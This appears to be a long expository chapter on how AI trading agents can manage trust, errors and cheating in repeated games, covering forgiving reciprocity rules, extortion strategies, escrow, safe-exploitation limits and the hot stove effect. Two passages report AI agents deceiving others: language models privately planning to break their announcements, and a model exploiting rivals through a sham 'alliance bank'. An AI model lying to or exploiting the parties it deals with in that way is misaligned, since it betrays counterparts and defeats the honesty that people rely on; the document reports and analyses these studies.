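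Let *N* be the number of rounds in which the agent cooperated, *d* the number of unprovoked defections that followed and *p* the error rate. An honest counterpart would defect by mistake about *pN* times, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)*N*). The agent calculates

*z* = (*d* − *pN*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)*N*),

using 1 as the denominator if the standard deviation is smaller than that. It cooperates whatever the counterpart did last as long as *z* is below 2 and *N* is at least 5. Otherwise it plays ordinary tit for tat.

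With an error rate of 5%, an honest counterpart would defect about twice in 40 rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.38. Four defections give a *z* of 1.45, which the agent tolerates, but five give 2.18, which it does not. In 200 rounds, the agent would expect 10 defections and tolerate up to 16. The tolerated share falls from 10% to 8%, and it approaches the error rate as the record grows. A counterpart could still hide a few deliberate defections among the errors, but over a long relationship they would be too rare to matter much.

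In the seals example, the agent would respond to a supplier's fifth short delivery in 40 orders if honest suppliers fail on 5% of orders. Under the beta model, the chance of a full delivery would still be 86%, far above the 35% the firm needs to break even. The agent can respond while still judging the supplier worth buying from, because so many shortages are unlikely to be accidental. An honest supplier with bad luck would sometimes exceed the limit too, but it would face tit for tat rather than permanent punishment, and further full deliveries would bring it back within the limit.

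Hutter assumes that the agent knows the error rate or can estimate it from how often its own moves go wrong. But a purchasing agent's own error rate may be a poor guide to how often a supplier's warehouse makes mistakes. If the agent assumes 5% when the true rate is 1%, a supplier will make about 2 honest mistakes in 200 orders and can add 14 deliberate ones. The rule also ignores when defections happen. After 184 perfect rounds, it would allow 16 defections in a row, by which time the counterpart has almost certainly changed. A designer could fix this by also applying the same test to the last 20 orders.

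*Cumulative reciprocity* is a simpler rule that also uses the whole record. The player defects only when the counterpart's defections outnumber its own by more than a set threshold (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*). With a threshold of 2, a single error provokes no response, and a counterpart that always defects gets ahead by three defections before the player starts to match it. The rule doesn't require knowing the error rate, recovers quickly from mistakes and keeps the two players' average earnings equal. But in a population that follows it, players who always cooperate do just as well and can spread, which leaves the population open to defectors.

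### Three aims that conflict

A good tournament score does not show how a rule will fare once other people have studied it. Hutter therefore proposes three further aims. The rule should be *self-cooperating*, so that two copies of it keep cooperating despite errors. This matters if a company deploys many copies of one agent or competitors imitate it. The rule should also be *cooperation-inducing*, so that a counterpart trying to earn as much as possible does best by cooperating. Finally, it should be *adaptive*, earning close to the maximum against simple counterparts, including those that always cooperate or always defect.

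| Rule | Self-cooperating | Cooperation-inducing | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | No | Yes | No |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Yes | No | No |
| Generous or contrite tit for tat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Longterm tit for tat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Longterm, then best reply | No | No | Yes |

The last rule in the table starts by playing Longterm tit for tat and recording how often the counterpart cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes. Once it has at least ten rounds of data, it works out the most profitable reply to that pattern and switches to it if the expected gain is large enough. It beat every earlier strategy in Hutter's tests against 239 others, at error rates from 0 to 10%.

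However, two agents that both follow this rule end up defecting against each other. Each begins by forgiving the other's defections, so the most profitable reply for each is to defect. Once both defect, the best reply for each is to keep defecting. Adapting to a counterpart can also conflict with inducing it to cooperate, because under some *extortion strategies* the other player earns most by accepting an unequal share. An agent that always chooses the most profitable reply will accept that share.

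Hutter's solution is to let the agent return to Longterm tit for tat if its earnings since the switch are clearly lower than before, or if the counterpart is clearly earning more than the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation would give. The resulting rule cooperates with copies of itself, makes cooperation the best reply to it, and adapts to every counterpart that looks back only one round, except extortionists. It scored slightly lower than the version that never returns, but beat the best earlier strategies at every error rate.

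The third aim needs some caution outside a tournament. Hutter considers only the agent's own payoff, so adapting to a counterpart that always cooperates means cheating it. A firm that does not want its agent to cheat trusting suppliers can drop that part of the aim and still let the agent stop cooperating with suppliers that defect no matter what the agent does.

### How people respond when mistakes are common

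In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested whether people forgive more when they know that mistakes happen. At Harvard, 384 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, and each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. The computer reversed each move with a probability of 1/8 in most sessions, 1/16 in others, and zero in the rest. Participants knew the error rate and learned when their own moves had been reversed, but could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

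The researchers distinguish leniency, which is continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection, from forgiveness, which is cooperating again after punishing the partner. The table shows how often participants did each when cooperating gave the partner four times what the cooperator gave up.

| Chance of error | Leniency | Forgiveness | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% | 78% |
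| 1/16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1/8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

Errors made participants more patient, and many wrote afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to chance. Few participants used tit for tat when there were errors. Many waited for two or three defections in a row before responding, and some of these then stopped cooperating for good. The researchers found no sign that anyone used win-stay lose-shift, even where theory favoured it. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the experiment, from 2016.

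When cooperating gave the partner at least twice what it cost, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and the successful ones did not retaliate for a first defection. Always defecting did best when the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that a player who alternates between defection and cooperation can exploit a partner who waits for two defections in a row before retaliating. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the exploiter would average 4 a round and the partner 1.5. Few participants seem to have tried this, but a sales agent that had played thousands of simulated games might find it quickly.

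Language models can be sensitive to the same information. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, the older model GPT-4 began to cooperate again after a defection when it was told that other players sometimes make mistakes. A sentence like that in an agent's instructions could change its response to every counterpart, including those that defect on purpose.

### Counterparts that are learning too

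The rules so far are either fixed in advance or adapt to a counterpart that follows a simple pattern, but a counterpart may also be trying to learn how the agent behaves. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning method can guarantee good results with every such counterpart, even if each one would cooperate with some fixed strategy.

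The problem is simplest with an unforgiving partner. Suppose an agent must choose between two options, and its partner wants one of them but does not reveal which. The agent earns 2 a round as long as it chooses the right option, but after one wrong choice the partner switches permanently to a safe action and the agent earns only 1 a round. The agent cannot find out which option is right without risking this permanent loss, so the best it can do is guess, which earns an average of 1.5 a round.

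The theorem shows that this problem remains even when the partner is forgiving. For example, a buyer and a seller might each choose one of ten delivery days, earning 1 if they pick the same day and 0 otherwise. The seller always forgives, in the sense that the buyer's past choices do not affect what the buyer would eventually earn by staying with any one day. But the buyer may still settle on a day too early. The seller could choose at random until the buyer settles, and from then on match the buyer only on Tuesdays, which the buyer had already given up on.

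A buyer that never settles on a day may instead give up on each one too soon. If it tries Tuesday for ten weeks, the seller might have started matching it in the eleventh. If it then tries Wednesday for twenty weeks, the seller might not have matched it until the twenty-first. Loftin and Oliehoek show that every learning method does worse than the best fixed choice against some forgiving partner. With ten options, the shortfall can be about a third of the maximum payoff.

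These partners are contrived because they must know the agent's learning method and plan around it. For methods that may or may not settle, the proof relies on partners that no computer program could implement, so it remains open whether some program could succeed with every partner that is also a program. Still, the result shows that good performance always depends on assumptions about the counterpart, such as how long it takes to respond. The agent can make the counterpart's learning easier by telling it the rule, for example that the agent will pay in advance again after three full deliveries.

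A learning agent also needs a suitable measure of success. Many methods are designed to minimise *regret*, the difference between what the agent earned and what it could have earned with another strategy. The usual definition assumes the counterpart would have made the same moves regardless. Suppose an agent has cooperated with a tit-for-tat player for 100 rounds and earned 300. Under that assumption, defecting every time would have earned 500, so the agent appears to have lost 200 by cooperating. But the tit-for-tat player would have defected from the second round on, so the agent would have earned 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104.

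*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows that when both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma minimise the usual measure of regret, they end up defecting. Each gets a payoff of 0.2 on the paper's scale, while two tit-for-tat players would get 0.6 each. The paper proposes a measure that lets the counterpart's responses change along with the agent's strategy, and tit for tat has low regret by that measure. The usual measure ignores those changes, and a firm could make the same error when it reviews its purchasing agent's logs. If it assumes that the supplier would have delivered just as well regardless, paying every invoice late will seem to save money with no downside.

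Liu and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot reliably keep the new kind of regret low unless its counterparts have imperfect memory. Their algorithms assume that old events influence a counterpart less and less over time. This rules out grim trigger, under which a single early mistake would determine how the counterpart behaves from then on. Although the agent cannot choose how long its counterparts remember, it can let its own response to an old defection fade, so that cooperation can resume with a supplier that is still learning how to deal with it.

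## Limiting what a dishonest counterpart can gain

If an agent promises to resume paying in advance after three full deliveries, a dishonest supplier knows it can fill three orders and then keep the next payment without delivering. Any fixed rule for taking larger risks with counterparts that have good records can be exploited this way. The agent can try to detect such plans, or it can arrange its dealings so that even a successful cheat gains little.

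### Gaming a record

A dishonest supplier's simplest plan is to fill small orders honestly, then keep the first large payment. This may not take long. In the trust game, two honest dealings raise the beta model's estimate that a stranger will deal honestly from 0.50 to 0.75, above the break-even probability of 2/3.

A patient counterpart can instead defect rarely enough that its defections look like honest errors. The agent that used Hutter's Longterm tit for tat and overestimated its supplier's error rate would tolerate 14 deliberate shortages in 200 orders. The supplier saves $180 each time it leaves out 200 seals, so it would gain $2,520, about an eighth of the $20,000 profit it would make honestly. The firm would pay $3,220 for replacements.

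People in Schweitzer's experiment trusted sooner after a promise, so a supplier can get a large payment earlier by making one. A supplier that plans to disappear once it has the money loses nothing by breaking that promise.

Better learning does not remove the problem. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *On the Exploitability of FTRL Dynamics*, study a large family of learning rules under which a player gradually shifts towards the options that have earned the most so far. They prove that, in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent who can foresee these shifts can exploit any such learner that adjusts at a constant rate and has inferior options to try. The learner loses more if it has many inferior options or adjusts slowly. Deceptive opponents can also often mislead programs that look for an opponent's weaknesses, according to Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Safe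 and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*.

### Extortion

A counterpart can also take more than its share quite openly. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix the relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. An extortioner uses this to keep its own gain over mutual defection, which pays 1 point a round, at a multiple of its counterpart's gain. With a factor of 3,

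extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (counterpart's average − 1).

*Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) gives the formulas for such rules. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one version of the extortioner cooperates with probability 9/13 after mutual cooperation and 7/13 after it has defected against a cooperating counterpart. It defects whenever the counterpart defected in the previous round. Against a counterpart that always cooperates, it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. The counterpart earns 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 1.91, while the extortioner averages 3.73. If the counterpart cooperates less, both earn less, and the extortioner loses three times as much. But 1.91 is more than the 1 that each earns from mutual defection, so an agent that believes the extortioner will never change earns most by always cooperating.

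An agent may gain by refusing to give in if the extortioner can change its strategy. Chen and Fu call a strategy *unbending* if an extortioner that faces it earns most by offering a fair split. Generous tit for tat that forgives one defection in three is one example. Against it, the extortioner above earns about 2.68 a round, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and it would earn even less with a higher factor. The agent earns 1.56 a round while it refuses, 0.35 less than it would by giving in, so it loses 3.5 points over ten rounds. If the extortioner then switches to mutual cooperation, the agent earns 3 a round instead of 1.91 and makes up the loss within four rounds.

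Experiments disagree about how often this works. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier study by Hilbe and colleagues in which people cooperated half as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones. The extortionate programs beat their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs did. The paper's own experiment found the opposite, with extortionate programs earning more than generous ones, and it suggests that the people in the earlier study had too little time to learn. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortioners hold out longer when they earn a bonus for being competitive. A sales agent whose owner rewards it for beating customers might also hold out longer.

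Extortion seems to do badly over longer periods. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) found that generous strategies replaced extortioners in evolving populations, except in very small groups. *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Young, 2017) shows that tit for tat is an efficient defence when players take turns, as buyers and sellers usually do, although it still handles errors poorly.

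### Announcements and private plans

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often AI agents break their word and whether they plan to. The researchers put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five that played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan that included the action it intended to take. The agents then announced their actions in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements, and finally chose what to do, which could differ from what they had announced. After each round, they saw everyone's actions and payoffs and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and these ratings fed into their next plans. The researchers ran each combination of models and game 20 times.

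Recording all three steps made it possible to distinguish a change of mind from a planned deviation, where the private plan already differed from the announcement. The table shows the share of announcements that agents broke in groups where all five used the same model. The figures in brackets are planned deviations as a share of all announcements.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
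|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma (five diners split a bill) | 97% (97%) | 27% (26%) | 98% (98%) |
| El Farol (a bar is fun only if under half go) | 49% (16%) | 37% (27%) | 99% (99%) |
| Tragedy of the commons (overfishing empties a lake) | 74% (40%) | 54% (48%) | 10% (3%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma (one must give up a gain or all lose) | 29% (1%) | 62% (28%) | 66% (57%) |
| Public goods (a shared pool rewards free riders) | 26% (24%) | 20% (18%) | 88% (83%) |
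| Weakest link (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 15% (12%) | 0% (0%) | 25% (19%) |

When agents broke an announcement, they had usually planned to. GPT-5.2 was an exception in El Farol and the volunteer's dilemma, where it more often announced its real plan and then did something else. No model was honest or dishonest throughout, so a counterpart's honesty in one kind of dealing is weak evidence of its honesty in another.

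Breaking an announcement sometimes helped the other agents. In the diner's dilemma, everyone earns 3 if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. A lone diner who orders the expensive dish earns 6.80 and leaves the others with 1.80 each. The GPT agents announced cheap orders and placed expensive ones, so they all earned 2. The Llama agents announced expensive orders and placed cheap ones, and averaged 2.99. The Claude agents all lied in the first round, then mostly told the truth about their expensive orders. They still earned 2 each, yet their average trust rating rose from 1.0 to 2.9. Their ratings tracked honesty more than cooperation, and a purchasing agent that keeps a single trust score could make the same mistake by giving a high score to a supplier that admits it will deliver late.

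Shi and colleagues also mixed the models. These are the average payoffs in the diner's dilemma when one agent joined four agents of another model and announced first:

| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent earned | Others earned, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
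| GPT | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, as if an announcement were a commitment. The others then ordered the expensive dish. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The lone Llama earned even less when it announced last, after hearing everyone else (0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents). But two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT agents, so results from one pairing can't be used to predict who will exploit whom in another.

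In the public goods game, the gaps never exceeded 0.45, but in El Farol a lone Claude agent earned up to 8.51 more than the four Llama agents in its group. The Llama agents lost almost nothing by playing with Claude, however, because they also earned about zero in all-Llama groups.

The agents had instructions to maximise their own payoffs and faced no penalty in the games for acting differently from what they had announced. Their private plans are also generated text and may not reflect what determined their final choices. The rates therefore do not predict how often a sales agent would lie to a customer, but they give a designer good reason to treat an announcement as worthless unless something of value backs it.

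A counterpart may also behave well only towards its equals. In January 2026, an experimenter had four models play So Long Sucker, a game in which a player must eventually betray an ally to win. Gemini 3 Flash won 9% of the short games and 90% of the long ones. It offered to keep the other players' chips safe in an "alliance bank", then kept them for itself. When it played against three copies of itself, it never mentioned the bank and took turns fairly. Across 162 games, the models' private notes contradicted their public statements 107 times. The other models were weaker players than Gemini, so its win rate is weak evidence of how the trick would work on a more careful agent.

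### People who exploit machines

Human counterparts may treat an agent worse than they would treat a person. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had 403 Americans play a one-round trust game with either a person or an AI agent. The first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chose between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. Second players honoured a person's trust 75% of the time, but an AI agent's only 34% of the time.

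Participants did not expect the AI agent to be selfish. Before they learned its choice, 83% predicted that it would trust them, compared with 79% for a human partner. People also cooperated less with AI agents in the prisoner's dilemma (36% compared with 49%). The difference was small and could be due to chance in a game where betraying a cooperative partner would have lowered their own payoff, which suggests self-interest rather than hostility to machines. LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* quotes Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher, as saying that people will use a robot selfishly once they realise that it will cooperate no matter what.

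The trustor in this game gains 40 points if the counterpart behaves well and loses 30 if betrayed, so trusting breaks even when the probability of good conduct is 43%. A person who trusted these Americans would have averaged 53 points, well above the safe 30, but an AI agent that did the same would have averaged only 24. So a designer would be wrong to set an agent's prior for human counterparts from data on how people treat each other.

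The effect varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the experiment in Japan, where 56% of trustees honoured an AI agent's trust and 66% honoured a person's, a difference that could be due to chance. Japanese participants who exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The Japanese data date from 2021, and people have dealt with many more AI agents since then. Some participants may also have assumed that cheating a program harmed nobody, but cheating a purchasing agent harms the firm whose money it spends.

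### Refunds, inspections and escrow

Shi and colleagues could read the agents' private plans because they ran all the agents. A purchasing agent sees only what the supplier's agent announces and, later, what arrives. It can still make cheating unprofitable without knowing anybody's intentions.

A dishonest supplier can pass off a deliberate shortage as an honest miscount. If the contract makes the supplier refund the price of every missing seal, leaving out 200 seals saves it $180 but costs it $200 in refunds. The refund also applies to honest miscounts, so the agent does not have to decide whether the supplier lied.

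That works if the agent counts every delivery. If it counts only a randomly chosen share *r* of them, the refund has to be larger. With a refund of twice the price, a short delivery earns the supplier an average of

180 − 400*r*

dollars, so cheating stops paying once the agent counts 45% of deliveries. A refund of five times the price lowers that share to 18%. But large refunds also punish honest mistakes, and an honest supplier would raise its price to cover them. Nor does any refund help against a supplier that has already vanished.

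Escrow deals with that danger. When the firm pays $1,000 in advance to save $150, it needs an 87% chance of delivery to break even. If a third party holds the money until the seals arrive, for a $20 fee, the firm saves $130 when they do. If they don't arrive, the firm gets its $1,000 back and buys elsewhere, losing only the fee and some time. The break-even probability falls to 20/150, or about 13%, so the firm can deal with suppliers it knows very little about.

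The third party has to be independent. Gemini's alliance bank looked like escrow, but one of the players ran it. Somebody also has to decide when the order is complete, because a dishonest customer could receive 1,000 seals and report 800. Escrow ends when the third party releases the money, so it does not protect the firm from seals that crack six months later.

### Risking only past winnings

When a dealing has no escrow and no easy way to check the counterpart, the agent can only limit how much it risks. Research on poker offers a rule for doing this that comes with a guarantee. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an *equilibrium strategy* guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. A player can earn more by exploiting an opponent's habits, but an opponent who has only faked those habits can then exploit the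 player.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, found a way to exploit an opponent without giving up the guarantee, after earlier conjecturing that none existed. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain how it works. The player keeps a running balance that starts at zero. When the opponent makes a mistake that gives the player more than the value of the game, the player adds the excess, called a *gift*, to the balance. The player exploits the opponent only when the most it could lose on average by doing so is no larger than the balance, and otherwise plays the safe strategy.

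Suppose two people bet a dollar a round on rock-paper-scissors, and anyone who answers too late forfeits the dollar. Choosing at random guarantees an average gain of zero. If the opponent forfeits once, the player has received a $1 gift and can risk that dollar by playing paper once against an opponent who seems to favour rock. A dollar won by luck is not a gift, because a random player loses dollars that way as often as it wins them.

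The guarantee concerns averages, and it covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* adapts the idea to games where both sides can gain, such as trade, by letting the agent choose a safety margin and combine it with its confidence in a prediction. More recent work such as *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) calculates the worst case of each exploitative response before the agent uses it.

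A trading agent can use a simpler version, because it always has the safe option of not dealing. Suppose it starts with $10 at risk, and each honest dealing earns half the stake, as in the trust game with a reliable trustee. The agent adds these profits to its limit and never stakes more than the limit:

| Honest dealings so far | Most the agent will stake |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 |
| 2 | $22.50 |
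| 4 | $50.63 |
| 6 | $113.91 |
| 8 | $256.29 |
| 9 | $384.43 |
| 10 | $576.65 |

After ten honest dealings, the agent can risk $500 on the next. If the trustee then keeps the largest stake the limit allows, the agent loses its $567 of profit and its original $10. It can never lose more than that $10 overall, however well the counterpart pretends. This is guaranteed, not just true on average, and the agent doesn't need to estimate reliability. But the guarantee applies to each counterpart separately, so a cheat that keeps returning under new names could take $10 each time unless the agent also limits its total losses to newcomers.

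The growing limit also gives a dishonest trustee a reason to wait. Cheating on a stake of *S* earns it 3*S*. If it instead returns half and cheats on the next, larger stake, it earns 1.5*S* now and 4.5*S* later, provided there is another dealing. Waiting earns more on average if the chance of another dealing is above 1/3. Once the stakes stop growing, the threshold rises back to the usual 1/2. The agent should therefore be most careful when a counterpart reaches the largest order the firm will ever place.

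### What a low limit costs

Suppose a counterpart is willing to make $500 deals from the start, and each would earn the agent $250. The table compares four starting limits over ten deals. The last column assumes 60% of counterparts are honest and the others keep the first payment and never deal with the agent again.

| Starting limit | Honest dealings before the first of $500 | Largest overall loss | Profit with an honest counterpart | Average profit |
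|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10 | $10 | $567 | $336 |
| $50 | 6 | $50 | $1,520 | $892 |
| $100 | 4 | $100 | $1,906 | $1,104 |
| $500 | 0 | $500 | $2,500 | $1,300 |

The safest starting limit earns by far the least. Starting at $500 earns the most on average, even though a single dealing of that size would lose an average of $50, because the agent stops dealing with a cheat after one payment but continues with an honest partner for nine more payments. Starting at $100 lowers the average profit by only 15% but cuts the largest loss by 80%. If only one counterpart in ten were honest, starting at $500 would lose $200 on average, while starting at $50 or $100 would earn a little over $100. A sensible starting limit is therefore closer to the most the firm can comfortably lose than to a token sum.

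Real profits are usually smaller than half the stake, so the limit grows more slowly. The pump manufacturer saves 15 cents on each dollar of seals, so it would need 28 perfect orders to raise its limit from $10 to $500. An agent that stakes its whole limit every time also has nothing left after one total loss, even an accidental one. If it stakes half instead, such a loss only halves the limit, but in the trust game it would need 21 honest dealings rather than ten to reach a stake of $500.

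In some games, no strategy can avoid this trade between safety and profit. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves this for matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose a player has a possibly wrong prediction of the opponent's choice. If a strategy falls at most 1 − λ short of the best possible payoff when the prediction is right, it can fall short by 1 + λ or more when the prediction is wrong. The two shortfalls add up to 2 at best, so a player can reduce one only by increasing the other.

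An honest counterpart may also take a low limit as a sign that the agent distrusts it. Fetchenhauer and colleagues suggest that people dislike signalling distrust. They probably dislike receiving the signal as well, and a sales manager might prefer a customer that places a larger order. The agent can soften this by giving every newcomer the same limit and explaining how it grows.

But an explanation will not make tiny orders worth filling. An honest supplier that earns 10% makes a dollar on a $10 order, which may not cover the packing. A supplier that plans to steal a large payment later can treat the small losses as an investment. A very strict limit might therefore drive away honest suppliers and keep the dishonest ones. Where escrow is available, the agent could offer it for a full-sized first order, which would give an honest supplier a reason to stay while preventing a dishonest one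 from taking the payment without delivering.

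## Preventing suspicion from becoming permanent

An agent that stops dealing with a counterpart learns nothing more about it, so its last estimate stays the same even if it was wrong. If the agent sets a low limit on dealings instead, it can still see how the counterpart behaves.

Suppose an agent plays the trust game with a break-even probability of 2/3. Its prior for a new counterpart is equivalent to three good dealings and one bad one, so its estimate starts at 0.75, and it keeps dealing as long as the estimate is at least 2/3. If the first dealing fails, the estimate drops to 3/5 and the agent stops. A counterpart that acts well 90% of the time has a 10% chance of losing the agent at the first dealing and about a 14% chance of losing it eventually. The agent never discovers this mistake, because the dealings that would have raised its estimate never happen.

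The opposite mistake, trusting an unreliable counterpart, corrects itself. A counterpart that acts well only half the time may begin with a success, which raises the agent's estimate of its reliability to 0.80. But the agent keeps dealing with it, sees the failures and gives up after about seven more dealings on average. Nearly all the lasting errors are about reliable counterparts the agent has dropped.

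### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They used the effect to explain why a learner that repeats what went well and avoids what went badly will seem to dislike risk or change even if it doesn't.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the learner doesn't have to give up completely for this to happen. In the paper's example, payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries something twice, then tries it ten more times if the average of the first two payoffs was positive, but only once more if it was negative. The learner then averages all the payoffs. This estimate is −0.141 on average, and it is negative for 59% of learners.

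The bias arises because later evidence dilutes good luck more than bad luck. A learner whose first two payoffs average +1 has a total of 2. Ten more payoffs add nothing on average, so its final figure is about 2/12, or 0.17. A learner that starts with an average of −1 has a total of −2 and sees only one more payoff, so its final figure is about −2/3. In general, if the learner makes *k* first trials, then *h* more after a good start or *l* more after a bad one, and payoffs have a standard deviation of σ, the average error is

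−σ√*k*(*h* − *l*)/(√(2π)(*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*)).

The error disappears if *h* and *l* are equal and grows as payoffs vary more. If the learner in the example made no further trials after a bad start, the error would be −0.235. An agent that reduces its orders from a disappointing supplier instead of stopping them therefore makes a smaller error of the same kind.

The effect persists even when learners update their beliefs correctly. Denrell proves that learners who follow Bayes' rule are right on average across everything they might be learning about. But when payoffs and priors are both normally distributed, more than half of these learners still end up with an estimate below the average, offset by a minority with high estimates.

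### Feedback on everyone

Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested in 2010 whether missing feedback keeps people too pessimistic about strangers. According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, each of the 120 participants had €7.50 and watched 56 short videos of other people. For each person, they decided whether to hand over the money. It would then grow to €30, which that person could share equally or keep. Participants expected 52% to share, but 80% did. Trusting breaks even if half of people share, so participants' estimate implied an average gain of 30 cents, while the actual average gain was €4.50.

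One group learned what every person in the videos had done. Another learned this only about the people they had trusted, and a third learned nothing. According to PsyBlog, the first group's estimate rose to 71%. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues write in *Trust as a personal resource* that this group's bias vanished, although 71% is below the true figure. The other two groups did not notice that they had been too pessimistic.

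The second group's failure to learn is surprising. Someone who trusted half of the 56 people would have seen about 22 of those 28 share the money, which should have raised an estimate of 52% considerably. Perhaps these participants credited the result to their skill at picking honest people. The experiment also can't show where the pessimism came from, since participants had it before the first video.

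People may overcome suspicion more easily than a program would, because they trust more often than their own estimates justify. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two studies in which participants could keep $5 or pass it to a stranger, who received $20 and could return $10. Given how likely participants thought a return was, and the odds they required before entering a lottery, only 30% should have passed the money. In fact 64% did so in one study and 56% in the other, and most strangers returned the $10. Whatever their motive, those who passed the money gave themselves a chance to learn how a stranger would respond. An agent that trusts only when its estimate justifies it needs another way to get that evidence.

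Full feedback would sometimes make an agent less trusting. For example, an agent dealing with the Americans who honoured an AI agent's trust only 34% of the time would have learned to be more careful.

### Distrust that provokes bad conduct

An agent's distrust can also change how its counterpart behaves. In the trust game, honesty pays the trustee only if the chance of another dealing is at least 1/2. Suppose the agent's hesitation convinces the trustee that this chance has fallen from 90% to 40%. Honesty is then worth $2.50 per dollar staked instead of $15, and the trustee can get $3 by keeping everything. Even if both are programs without feelings, the trustee keeps the money, and the agent records a betrayal that its own hesitation caused.

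With people, resentment may add to the problem. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that people feel hurt and angry when others do not trust them. Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007), in *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, examined the reverse, in which people honour trust because they believe someone has placed it in them. Fetchenhauer and colleagues also cite a study that followed nearly 20,000 Americans for four years and found that cynical people experienced more disrespect, and that disrespect made people more cynical.

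*The Rupture and Repair of Cooperation in Borderline Personality Disorder* (King-Casas, Sharp and colleagues, 2008) examines how players stop such a decline, and why some fail to. Each healthy trustor played ten rounds with one of 38 healthy trustees or one of 55 trustees with borderline personality disorder, a psychiatric condition that involves unstable relationships and difficulty trusting others. Trustors could send up to $20 a round. They sent similar amounts to both groups at first, but less to the trustees with the disorder in later rounds. By the tenth round, they sent these trustees only about 35% of their money, according to National Geographic's *Why cooperation is hard for people with borderline personality disorder*. The researchers then had 68 other healthy trustors play against a program that imitated each kind of trustee. Cooperation broke down again when the program imitated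 trustees with the disorder, so the trustees' behaviour was enough to cause the decline.

When a trustor sent $5 or less, healthy trustees repaid at least a third of the tripled money 45% of the time, compared with 25% for trustees with the disorder. King-Casas and colleagues call such a repayment, which left the trustor with no loss, *coaxing*. Trustors who received it sent more for up to four rounds, while transfers stayed low without it. But the researchers did not assign trustees to coax, so some of those trustors might have become more generous anyway.

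Brain scans suggest why some trustees didn't try to repair trust. In healthy trustees, the anterior insula, a region that responds to broken social norms, was more active the less money they received. King-Casas and colleagues found no such pattern in trustees with the disorder and infer that a small transfer did not violate their expectations. A player who expects distrust sees nothing to repair, and the trustor may take this inaction as further bad faith. The difficulty may be specific to the trustee's role. *The paradoxical decline and growth of trust* describes a later study in which patients played the trustor and sent as much as healthy people did, both when a partner broke trust and when the partner tried to restore it.

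### Distrust that spreads

After a bad experience with one supplier, an agent might become wary of others that had nothing to do with it. Schwerter and Zimmermann (2019), in *Determinants of Trust*, tested for this in people. Each participant earned €10 with a partner by doing a typing task, and the partner then either split the money or kept it all. Participants next learned that exactly half of all partners had shared, and decided how much of another €5 to risk by sending it to a different stranger. Any amount they sent was doubled.

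Participants whose partner had shared sent €2.49 on average, compared with €1.13 for those whose partner had kept everything. The first group expected to get back 91 cents for each euro sent, and the second expected 60. Yet they all knew how common sharing was, so they could learn nothing more about the next person from their own partner's choice. When a computer decided at random whether to pay participants for the task, the paid ones sent only 29 cents more than the unpaid ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

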